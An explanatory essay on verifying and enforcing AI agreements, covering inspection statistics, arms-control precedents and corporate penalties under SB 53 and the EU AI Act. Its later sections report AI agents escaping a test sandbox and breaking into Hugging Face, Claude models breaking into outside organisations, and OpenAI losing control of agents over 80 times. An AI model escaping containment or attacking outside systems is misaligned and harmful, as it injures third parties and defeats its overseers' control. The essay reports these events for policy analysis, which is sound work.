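The tests may not be independent. Power records can reveal a data centre by its high, steady electricity use, but cryptocurrency mines use electricity in the same way, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mines in the United States. A mine may also look like a data centre in satellite images. If half the sites that fail one test without being in breach also fail the other, a site that fails both has only about a 25% chance of being in breach. If the second test always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 15%.

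Shared weaknesses also cause inspectors to miss breaches. Inspectors could investigate any site that fails either test. If the tests are independent, they would miss only 1% of breaches but would get about ten false alarms for every 100 sites. If the same circumstance defeats both tests, they could still miss 10% of breaches.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. This is more convincing for power sensors and whistleblowers than for whistleblowers and interviews, which both depend on the same employees being willing to talk. Counting layers can therefore exaggerate how much protection they give.

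False alarms become a bigger problem as the rules cover smaller sites. With one guilty site among 10,000, the same test would flag 500 innocent sites, and a flagged site would have about a 1 in 560 chance of being guilty. Even if two independent tests flagged a site, the chance would be only 3%. In that case, the first alarm is a reason to look more closely but not enough to justify a penalty.

Nobody knows the true share of sites in breach, so these percentages are only as accurate as the guess at that share. A detection rate also means little without a time period. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a secret site each month, they have a 59% chance of finding it within four months, roughly the 120 days in the invented agreement. To have a 90% chance over the same period, they would need a monthly chance of about 44%.

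### Inspection and secrecy

The evidence inspectors most want is often what the inspected party guards most closely. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme that would require companies to declare their model weights, training data and code. A rival that obtained these could copy years of work, and a hostile state might use them for weapons.

One answer is to let inspectors run a test without seeing what they are testing. The two sides could build a small computing centre together. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines so that they could trust the result, and the inspected party would control everything that left the building, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail". A hardware feature called Confidential Computing aims to do something similar inside a chip by letting only a program that both sides have approved work on encrypted data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried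 it in a pilot with Anthropic, but it shares the security weaknesses of other features of today's chips.

A fixed test also leaves no way to investigate an unexpected result. Human inspectors can do so, but they will remember any confidential information they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspections and then have their memories wiped, although nobody yet knows whether they would be reliable enough. Publishing the tests lets everyone check that they are fair, but also helps cheats prepare.

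Companies and evaluators have so far relied on redaction, which protects secrets but leaves outside readers with less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning without the missing evidence.

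Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a regulator or a second evaluator, who could check METR's conclusions in private.

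Redactions are not always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was withheld except where noted. It assessed the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside the companies, so the difference in redactions does not show that companies have become more secretive.

### Signs that detection is failing

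A long period without alarms may mean that everyone is complying or that inspectors are missing breaches. The parties can find out by testing the inspectors. One state could set up a mock undeclared site and tell only a neutral body about it, and the parties could then measure how long the inspectors take to find it. If the inspectors took 200 days in the invented agreement, the whole process would last 320 days, a month longer than the cheating state needs to reach the danger line.

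Other warning signs are visible without an exercise. The number of unaccounted-for chips may grow from one audit to the next, or suspicious readings may go unexplained for longer. Experienced inspectors may leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they used to inspect. Employees may stop submitting reports after a colleague is dismissed, and evaluators may start to say that they could not examine the most important questions.

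Repeatedly learning of breaches from defectors, journalists or victims is also a bad sign. Iran's secret nuclear sites and the Soviet biological programme both became known largely because people outside the inspection system spoke up, and the next violator may have no employees willing to do so.

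## Deciding that a breach has taken place

Evidence of a breach does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Governments were mostly debating how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that a state won't fear detection if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

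According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), an injured state may have larger plans that it doesn't want to endanger over a breach it can no longer prevent, and world opinion soon forgets. If the injured state merely restores the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, a cheat loses nothing by being caught and gains if it goes unnoticed. Iklé therefore wanted injured states to be ready to go further, even though this would mean higher military spending and a sharper arms race. This would require public support, so the evidence of a breach had to look authoritative and impartial.

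Accused states contest the evidence, and other governments often have reasons to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many of its allies, who then trusted later American accusations less. But Roberts suspects that some governments would rather argue about evidence than commit to penalties. Governments also tend to take less interest in distant breaches. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, as did East Asian states in Iraq's.

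Even the state that finds a breach may keep quiet. Declassified documents show that American leaders sometimes obscured nuclear violations when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would tempt other states to follow.

### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's ban, which began at a range of 500 km, did not cover sea-launched or air-launched missiles, which the parties could test from a fixed launcher on land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia allegedly exploited this exception. According to US intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 cruise missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with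 a banned range.

Russia began the tests in 2008, and American intelligence agencies took years to connect them. The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and formally accused it of a breach in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet earlier to protect the ratification of New START.

When the United States publicly accused Russia, it did not name the missile or describe the evidence. Russia denied any breach and complained that it had no details to answer. On 28 July 2014, it also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by installing Mk-41 launchers in Romania, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Russia claimed that the launchers, which were meant for missile defence, could fire banned cruise missiles.

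The treaty had a body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but it consisted of the parties themselves. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything, and between the meetings Russia reportedly began deploying the missile. In late 2017 the United States publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that it existed but claimed it had never flown as far as 480 km.

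President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's breach and China's absence from it. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation only on 4 December, almost five years after the United States first briefed them. The same day, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States did something similar for the launchers. American officials refused because an inspection could not confirm the missile's range, and they demanded that Russia destroy it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

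A neutral panel could have examined the American intelligence in private, which would have removed Russia's excuse that it did not know which missile was meant. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so engineers could have estimated it from the missile's fuel capacity and weight as well as from test flights. The panel could also have ruled on the Mk-41 launchers separately.

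But a ruling probably would not have saved the treaty. Russia had already built and deployed the missile, and no panel could have made it give the missile up or brought China into the treaty. The main benefit would have been time. If NATO's members had accepted a finding in 2014, they could have jointly pressured Russia for more than two years before deployment.

### Who decides

| Who decides | Speed | Independence | Record |
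|---|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | As fast as its own intelligence allows | None | The United States took six years from the first 9M729 tests to accuse Russia, which never accepted the accusation |
| A vote of members | Months or years | Limited, because governments consider their alliances | The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005, three years after the exposure of its secret sites |
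| A technical secretariat | Months or years, depending on access | Fairly high, though members fund it and choose its head | In January 2023 OPCW investigators blamed Syria for a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018 |
| A court | Weeks for an interim order, years for a judgment | High | France ignored an interim order against its nuclear tests in 1973 |
| The UN Security Council | Days if the permanent members agree, otherwise possibly never | Low | It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but Russia's veto ended its Syria investigation in 2017 |

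These bodies can also be combined. After Russia's veto ended the joint investigation in Syria, the OPCW's members, none of whom had a veto, voted in 2018 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The investigators' findings gave other members a basis for suspending some of Syria's rights in 2021. Together, a technical body and a majority vote achieved what the Security Council could not, though slowly.

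Commissions that need both sides' consent have a poor record in serious disputes. Roberts quotes an American defence secretary who called the commission for the 1972 arms treaties "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Such commissions are better suited to honest misunderstandings, which both sides want to clear up.

For the invented agreement, a technical secretariat should gather the facts and a small independent panel should decide whether a breach has taken place. Member states should be able to overrule the panel only by a large majority. A court would take too long, and at least some of the states with the most chips could probably block a finding in the Security Council with their own veto or an ally's.

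### Snapback in the Iran agreement

If the 2015 Iran agreement had required a Security Council vote to restore sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it to protect Iran. The negotiators instead made the return of sanctions the default. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day clock, and the old UN sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions on their own.

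The World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections work in much the same way. Wasil and colleagues note that a challenge inspection can start within 12 hours of notification and that the inspected state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it.

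Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt resolutions that would have extended sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*.

Russia and China deny that this use of snapback was valid. They argue that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the agreement in 2018, and Russia adds that the European states lost the right to use snapback by violating the agreement themselves. On this view, all the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution containing them reached its termination date. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran repeated the argument. France insists that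 it never violated the agreement, and Britain considers the sanctions binding on every UN member.

The dispute has moved to the bodies that are supposed to monitor the sanctions. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted in September 2026 to extend the mandate of an expert panel on the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, and that the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not work.

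In the same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The Council met on 27 October after another vote of 11 to 2, which was enough because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. But the meeting did not get inspectors back to the uranium. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) quotes the agency's director general saying its inspectors had been available to return "for many months".

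Snapback kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran, but a veto could still disable the committee and the experts who were supposed to check that states applied them. It also did not require a neutral finding that Iran was in breach, so the dispute shifted to whether the accusing states had the right to trigger snapback. A better version would specify who can trigger it, whether a state that has itself broken the agreement can still do so, and who would monitor the restored sanctions without needing a new vote.

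### How much proof is enough

A body that rules on breaches can find an innocent state in breach or clear a guilty one. Requiring stronger proof makes the first error less common and the second more common.

Iraq is the best-known example of a false accusation. The United States told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted months more to search, but the United States and its allies invaded in March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had got rid of its stockpiles years earlier. The case led Friend (2003), in *After Non-Detection, What?*, to reverse Iklé's question and ask what should happen when inspectors do not detect a breach. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the opposite error. Foreign governments could not disprove the story about contaminated meat, and the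 programme continued for more than a decade.

The right standard depends on how harmful each error would be. If W is the harm from acting against an innocent state and M is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, the parties should act when the probability of a breach is greater than:

W ÷ (W + M)

If letting a dangerous training run continue is nine times as harmful as wrongly shutting down an innocent site for a few weeks, the parties should order a shutdown whenever the probability of a breach is above 10%. If wrongful sanctions are three times as harmful as failing to punish a guilty state, the parties should impose sanctions only when the probability is above 75%. A site that failed one of the tests described earlier had about a 15% chance of being in breach, which is enough to justify a shutdown. A site that failed two independent tests had about a 77% chance, which is barely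 enough to justify sanctions.

An agreement should set a low standard of proof for inspections and temporary shutdowns and a higher one for penalties. The OPCW's investigators in Syria, who could not impose penalties, needed only "reasonable grounds" to assign blame.

The accused state usually controls the best evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice accepted that a state which cannot get direct proof from another's territory may rely more heavily on inference. An agreement can go further and make refusing an inspection itself a breach. The parties would then need to show only that inspectors asked to enter and the state refused. A refusal would not prove that the state was training a dangerous system, but treating it as a breach would remove the advantage of hiding the evidence.

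### Automatic triggers

The automatic inspections described earlier are an example of a wider method, in which a rule sets in advance the consequence of a measurable event, such as a broken seal or an unregistered chip.

Such triggers are easier to evade than human judgement, because a cheat knows exactly what will set them off. Russia's alleged missile tests would not have set off a simple trigger based on distance or one based on the type of launcher. Human analysts had to work out that the tests involved the same missile. Triggers also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures for AI would need constant revision.

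Governments are reluctant to bind themselves this way. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have freed the United States from the INF ban, under American law, once the president determined that Russia had tested or still possessed a banned missile. Congress dropped that provision from the final law and asked for a report on possible sanctions instead. This was probably wise, because the consequence would have been hard to reverse.

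Automatic triggers work best for steps that the parties can easily undo, such as an inspection or a temporary shutdown. People should judge the evidence before a lasting penalty, but they should have a deadline.

### A procedure for the invented agreement

The invented agreement allows 60 days between detecting a breach and making a finding. The following timetable would fit:

| Days after the alarm | Step | What happens if the accused state does not cooperate |
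|---|---|---|
| 0 | **Notice.** The secretariat tells the accused state and the other members which site and which rule are in question | The clock starts anyway |
| 3 | **Reply.** The state explains the alarm and hands over its records | The case continues without a reply |
| 4 | **Inspection.** Inspectors enter, compare chips with the register and copy computer logs | The refusal is itself a breach, and the panel can rule on it at once |
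| 10 | **Provisional measures.** The site switches off its chips, and inspectors seal the power supply | The secretariat informs all members, who can prepare their responses |
| 40 | **Draft findings.** The accused state has ten days to comment | The draft becomes final |
| 60 | **Decision.** A five-member panel rules, with no citizens of the accused or accusing states on it | The finding stands unless 15 of the other 19 states vote to reject it |

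Four days' warning is a compromise. A state could erase its logs in that time, but it would struggle to move 100,000 chips unnoticed. Erasing the logs would not help it much, because having undeclared chips would still be a breach.

Provisional measures (temporary orders that apply before a final decision) do the most to protect the time margin. If the state obeys, the secret run stops 130 days after it began instead of 240, and the margin grows from 49 days to 159. If it disobeys, the parties still have the original 49 days, and they know much earlier that they may need to use force or sanctions.

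A state may well disobey an order. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory, but France kept testing that summer and the next. Inspectors should therefore seal the power supply themselves rather than rely on the state to comply, though they can do this only if the state lets them in.

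The shutdown also needs a rule on when it ends. If it always lapsed on day 60, an accused state could escape by stalling. If it lasted until the panel was ready, an accuser could keep a rival's data centre closed by dragging out the case. One option is to let the shutdown lapse on day 60 only if inspectors have had full access throughout.

Accusers will often rely on secret intelligence. The panel could examine it in private and use it to justify an inspection, but should not base a finding on it alone. The accused state could not answer evidence it had never seen, and other governments would remember that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was wrong.

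This timetable speeds up the decision but not the detection of a breach, and within a year an alarm on day 120 would come too late for any procedure.

### Signs that decisions are failing

The clearest sign that a regime is failing to decide whether breaches have taken place is a growing number of accusations that never reach a finding. The parties should publish how many of each year's accusations led to a finding within 60 days and how many are still open. The IAEA's director general said in October 2026 that some of the agency's questions to Iran had been outstanding for more than five years.

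Accused states may start answering every accusation with one of their own, as Russia did with its complaint about the Mk-41 launchers. Members may keep asking for more evidence without saying what would satisfy them, or vote with their allies whatever the inspectors report. Posts on the deciding body may stay empty. States may also stop bringing cases and act on their own intelligence, possibly because they no longer expect the procedure to produce an answer in time.

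## Penalties for companies

A company can profit from breaking a safety rule even if a regulator catches it. If it earns an extra $500 million by releasing an AI model early and then pays a $1 million fine, it has good reason to do the same again. Even a far larger fine may not deter it if it expects never to have to pay.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker combined these two points in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. He later recalled that he started thinking about the subject when he was late for a student's exam and had to choose between a paid car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the risk of a ticket against the price of the car park and took the illegal space. On his account, a penalty deters a breach if:

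p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company has to pay the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $300 million to the company. If the chance of having to pay is 50%, the penalty must be more than $600 million to deter the breach. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must be more than $3 billion.

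The chance that a breach is penalised could realistically be as low as 10%, for example if a regulator notices 40% of breaches, gathers enough proof for half of those and wins half of the resulting court cases.

Doubling a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the chance of paying it, and costs the regulator much less. In practice the two are not equivalent. Studies of ordinary crime generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so a fine of $50 billion deters a company worth $10 billion no more than a fine of $10 billion would. Either fine may do little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt unless it beats its rivals.

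### When penalties drive honest companies away

Where joining is optional, as with the White House Accord, a penalty can also be too large. Regulators sometimes punish companies that have done nothing wrong. If such mistakes are common and the penalties are severe, a company that intends to follow the rules may be better off not joining.

A non-specialist posted a simple model of both limits on an online forum in August 2026. The penalty has to satisfy:

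(G + C − H) ÷ (p − q) < F < (V − C) ÷ q

V is the value of membership and C is the cost of following the rules. G is now the extra gain from secretly breaking them, not counting the compliance costs that a cheat saves, and H is the cost of hiding the breach. A cheat faces a penalty with probability p, and an honest member faces one by mistake with probability q.

In an example with invented numbers, membership is worth €480 million to a company and following the rules costs it €200 million. Cheating would bring in another €350 million and save the €200 million, but hiding it would cost €100 million, so the company would gain €450 million by cheating. Cheats have a 50% chance of being penalized and honest members a 6% chance. Cheating therefore raises the risk by 44 percentage points, and the penalty must be more than about €1.02 billion to deter it. Honest members gain €280 million by joining,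 but a 6% risk of a penalty above about €4.67 billion would cancel out that gain.

The range of acceptable penalties shrinks as detection gets worse. If the regulator penalises only a quarter of cheats, the minimum penalty rises to €2.37 billion. If it penalises fewer than about 16%, no penalty can both deter cheats and keep honest companies in the scheme. Low participation has a similar effect, because membership is worth less when fewer rivals join. The example assumes the scheme covers 60% of the industry's computing capacity. At 30%, the value of membership halves, and the largest penalty honest companies would accept falls to about €670 million, which is too small to deter cheating.

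The model covers one company making one decision, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI developer. But it shows why improving detection is usually better than raising fines: better detection deters cheats without scaring off honest companies. Companies cannot opt out of a statute in the same way, but they can leave a market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new AI model from the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable.

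### Choosing among penalties

Fines are only one of the tools available:

| Tool | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Breaches whose profits a regulator can estimate | A rich company may treat it as a price |
| Order to stop | Dangerous work that is still under way | Someone has to check that the company has stopped |
| Loss of licence or market access | Repeated or very dangerous breaches | It also hurts customers, so regulators hesitate to use it |
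| Civil liability, a duty to pay for harm caused | Harm to people who can show what they lost | Payment comes after the harm, which may exceed the company's assets |
| Personal liability | Decisions that a few managers control | Managers may avoid learning about problems |
| Leniency for self-reporting | Breaches that outsiders rarely detect | It can look like a reward for breaking the rule |
| Private claims, a right for others to enforce the rule | Cases that a regulator cannot or will not bring | They can be numerous, weak and slow |

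For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, an order to stop is the most useful of these penalties, because a fine cannot undo a finished training run. A regulator needs the power to issue such an order before a full trial, as with the provisional measures described earlier.

Taking away a company's licence is hard to reverse if the regulator or court was wrong. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, after which the firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

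Holding managers personally liable avoids the problem that companies may be unable to pay a penalty, or may pay it with shareholders' money. American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and a wilfully false certification is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Legislators could require similar certificates for safety tests. Prosecutors and regulators can also name managers in ordinary lawsuits. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced a suit against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit alleges that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, which is a separate matter from the security incidents discussed below.

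Leniency has worked well against price-fixing cartels, which are also secret. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to report a cartel that the department was not yet investigating. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A single AI company hiding its own breach has no partner to fear, so leniency would probably bring in fewer confessions, although the company's employees could report it first.

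### Escalating responses

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company does not cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice or a warning. A company that keeps breaking the rules faces civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. If it starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

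Starting with gentle steps and escalating to severe ones combines the managerial and enforcement views of treaty breaches, because the regulator helps companies that make honest mistakes and punishes those that cheat deliberately. Starting gently also saves the regulator's limited staff for the worst cases and avoids making a willing company hostile. But the gentle steps only work if the company believes the regulator would use the severe ones. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators with a very harsh penalty in reserve would seldom need to use it.

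Critics object that a regulator that spends years cooperating with an industry may end up serving it, a problem economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for technical knowledge or hope to work for them later. Before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later blamed both Boeing and the regulator's weak oversight.

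To guard against this danger, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at its negotiations, and the right to sue if the regulator fails to act. Groups such as the Midas Project might play this role for AI, but they work mainly from public documents and have no comparable rights.

The pyramid also works poorly for a breach that could cause a catastrophe in its first weeks, because a regulator cannot send a warning letter about a dangerous training run and wait to see whether the company improves. The regulator should stop the dangerous work first, then start near the bottom of the pyramid when choosing a penalty.

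### What the AI laws provide

The European Union, California and New York have all put limits on what an AI company can lose by breaking their rules:

| Law | Companies covered | Largest penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
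| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models above 1e26 operations | $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state's attorney general |

Illinois has its own law on advanced AI, SB 315. New York's legislature voted for penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million in negotiations with the governor.

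The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act comes closer than the state laws to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the AI Office can start by requesting information, then test the model itself, require changes, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU.

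California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report certain dangerous incidents. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek a fine for a breach, but the law creates no licence that could be suspended, and members of the public cannot sue over a breach of the framework. Only employees who assess or manage the relevant risks can bring a private claim, and only if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. An employee who shows that the report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

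The American fines are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. If that is right, the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The European limit of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The actual limit would probably be lower, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. For a company whose revenue has doubled since then, the limit would be 1.5% of current revenue.

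A $1 million fine cannot deter a breach worth more than $1 million under Becker's condition, even if the regulator catches every breach. The California law does not define how to count violations, so one episode might lead to several fines, but even fifty fines would total less than half a day's revenue. A $1.2 billion fine that a company had a 50% chance of paying would deter breaches worth up to $600 million.

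Under SB 53, an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could alarm customers and investors and help other people sue, so collecting fines may not be the law's main purpose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said that he and the governor had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The governor had vetoed his first attempt. OpenAI itself argued in August 2026 that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

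### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The AI agents escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) attributes the Claude break-ins to a testing partner that mistakenly gave the model real internet access in an environment that was supposed to be simulated.

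KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to produce such deception.

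KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The duty to report the incident may therefore depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much danger this revealed, and no court has ruled on this.

If a law applies only after deaths or injuries, regulators learn little from near misses. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports to avoid this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers that had disclosed such escapes, but KQED points out that the others may have had escapes they did not disclose.

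### Accusations against OpenAI in California

The Midas Project has made the first public accusations under SB 53. Its earliest, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards rule that OpenAI called ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

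*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the second accusation, which came in September. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documents for the three major releases that followed, including GPT-6 Astra.

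OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. OpenAI published evaluations of these models under the older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

This accusation looks easier to settle than the first, because it depends less on how to read an ambiguous sentence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have failed to publish the summaries that SB 53 requires. OpenAI might still show that its other evaluations met both duties. If it lost on all three releases and the court counted one violation for each, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

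A law that enforces whatever a company promises also gives it a reason to promise less, as Anthropic's thinner framework suggests. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, calls the requirement a very low floor for this reason. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, so long as it follows the current version and tells the truth about it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither claim is made directly under SB 53.

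The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper monitoring. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem. The state disputes how open OpenAI has been, complaining that the company had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

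California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The maximum for one defendant would be $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled users as one violation each, but $200,000 if it counted only 80 incidents. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is asking for a court order to change how the company works. The order could matter most, because it could impose continuing duties that SB 53 does not.

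According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state could not have cited them so easily if OpenAI had kept no records, so other companies may conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents or record them. A fixed reduction in penalties for prompt and complete reports would help, provided companies still had to stop dangerous work and compensate anyone they had harmed.

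Other authorities have opened inquiries. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the same attack, after a group of states wrote to the company demanding answers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

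### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

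OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. KultureGeek says the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg's request for comment. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not publicly opened a formal case or made a finding.

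The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not cover these tests. The definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. Such an exemption is sensible because researchers need to experiment with unfinished models, and early tests often go wrong.

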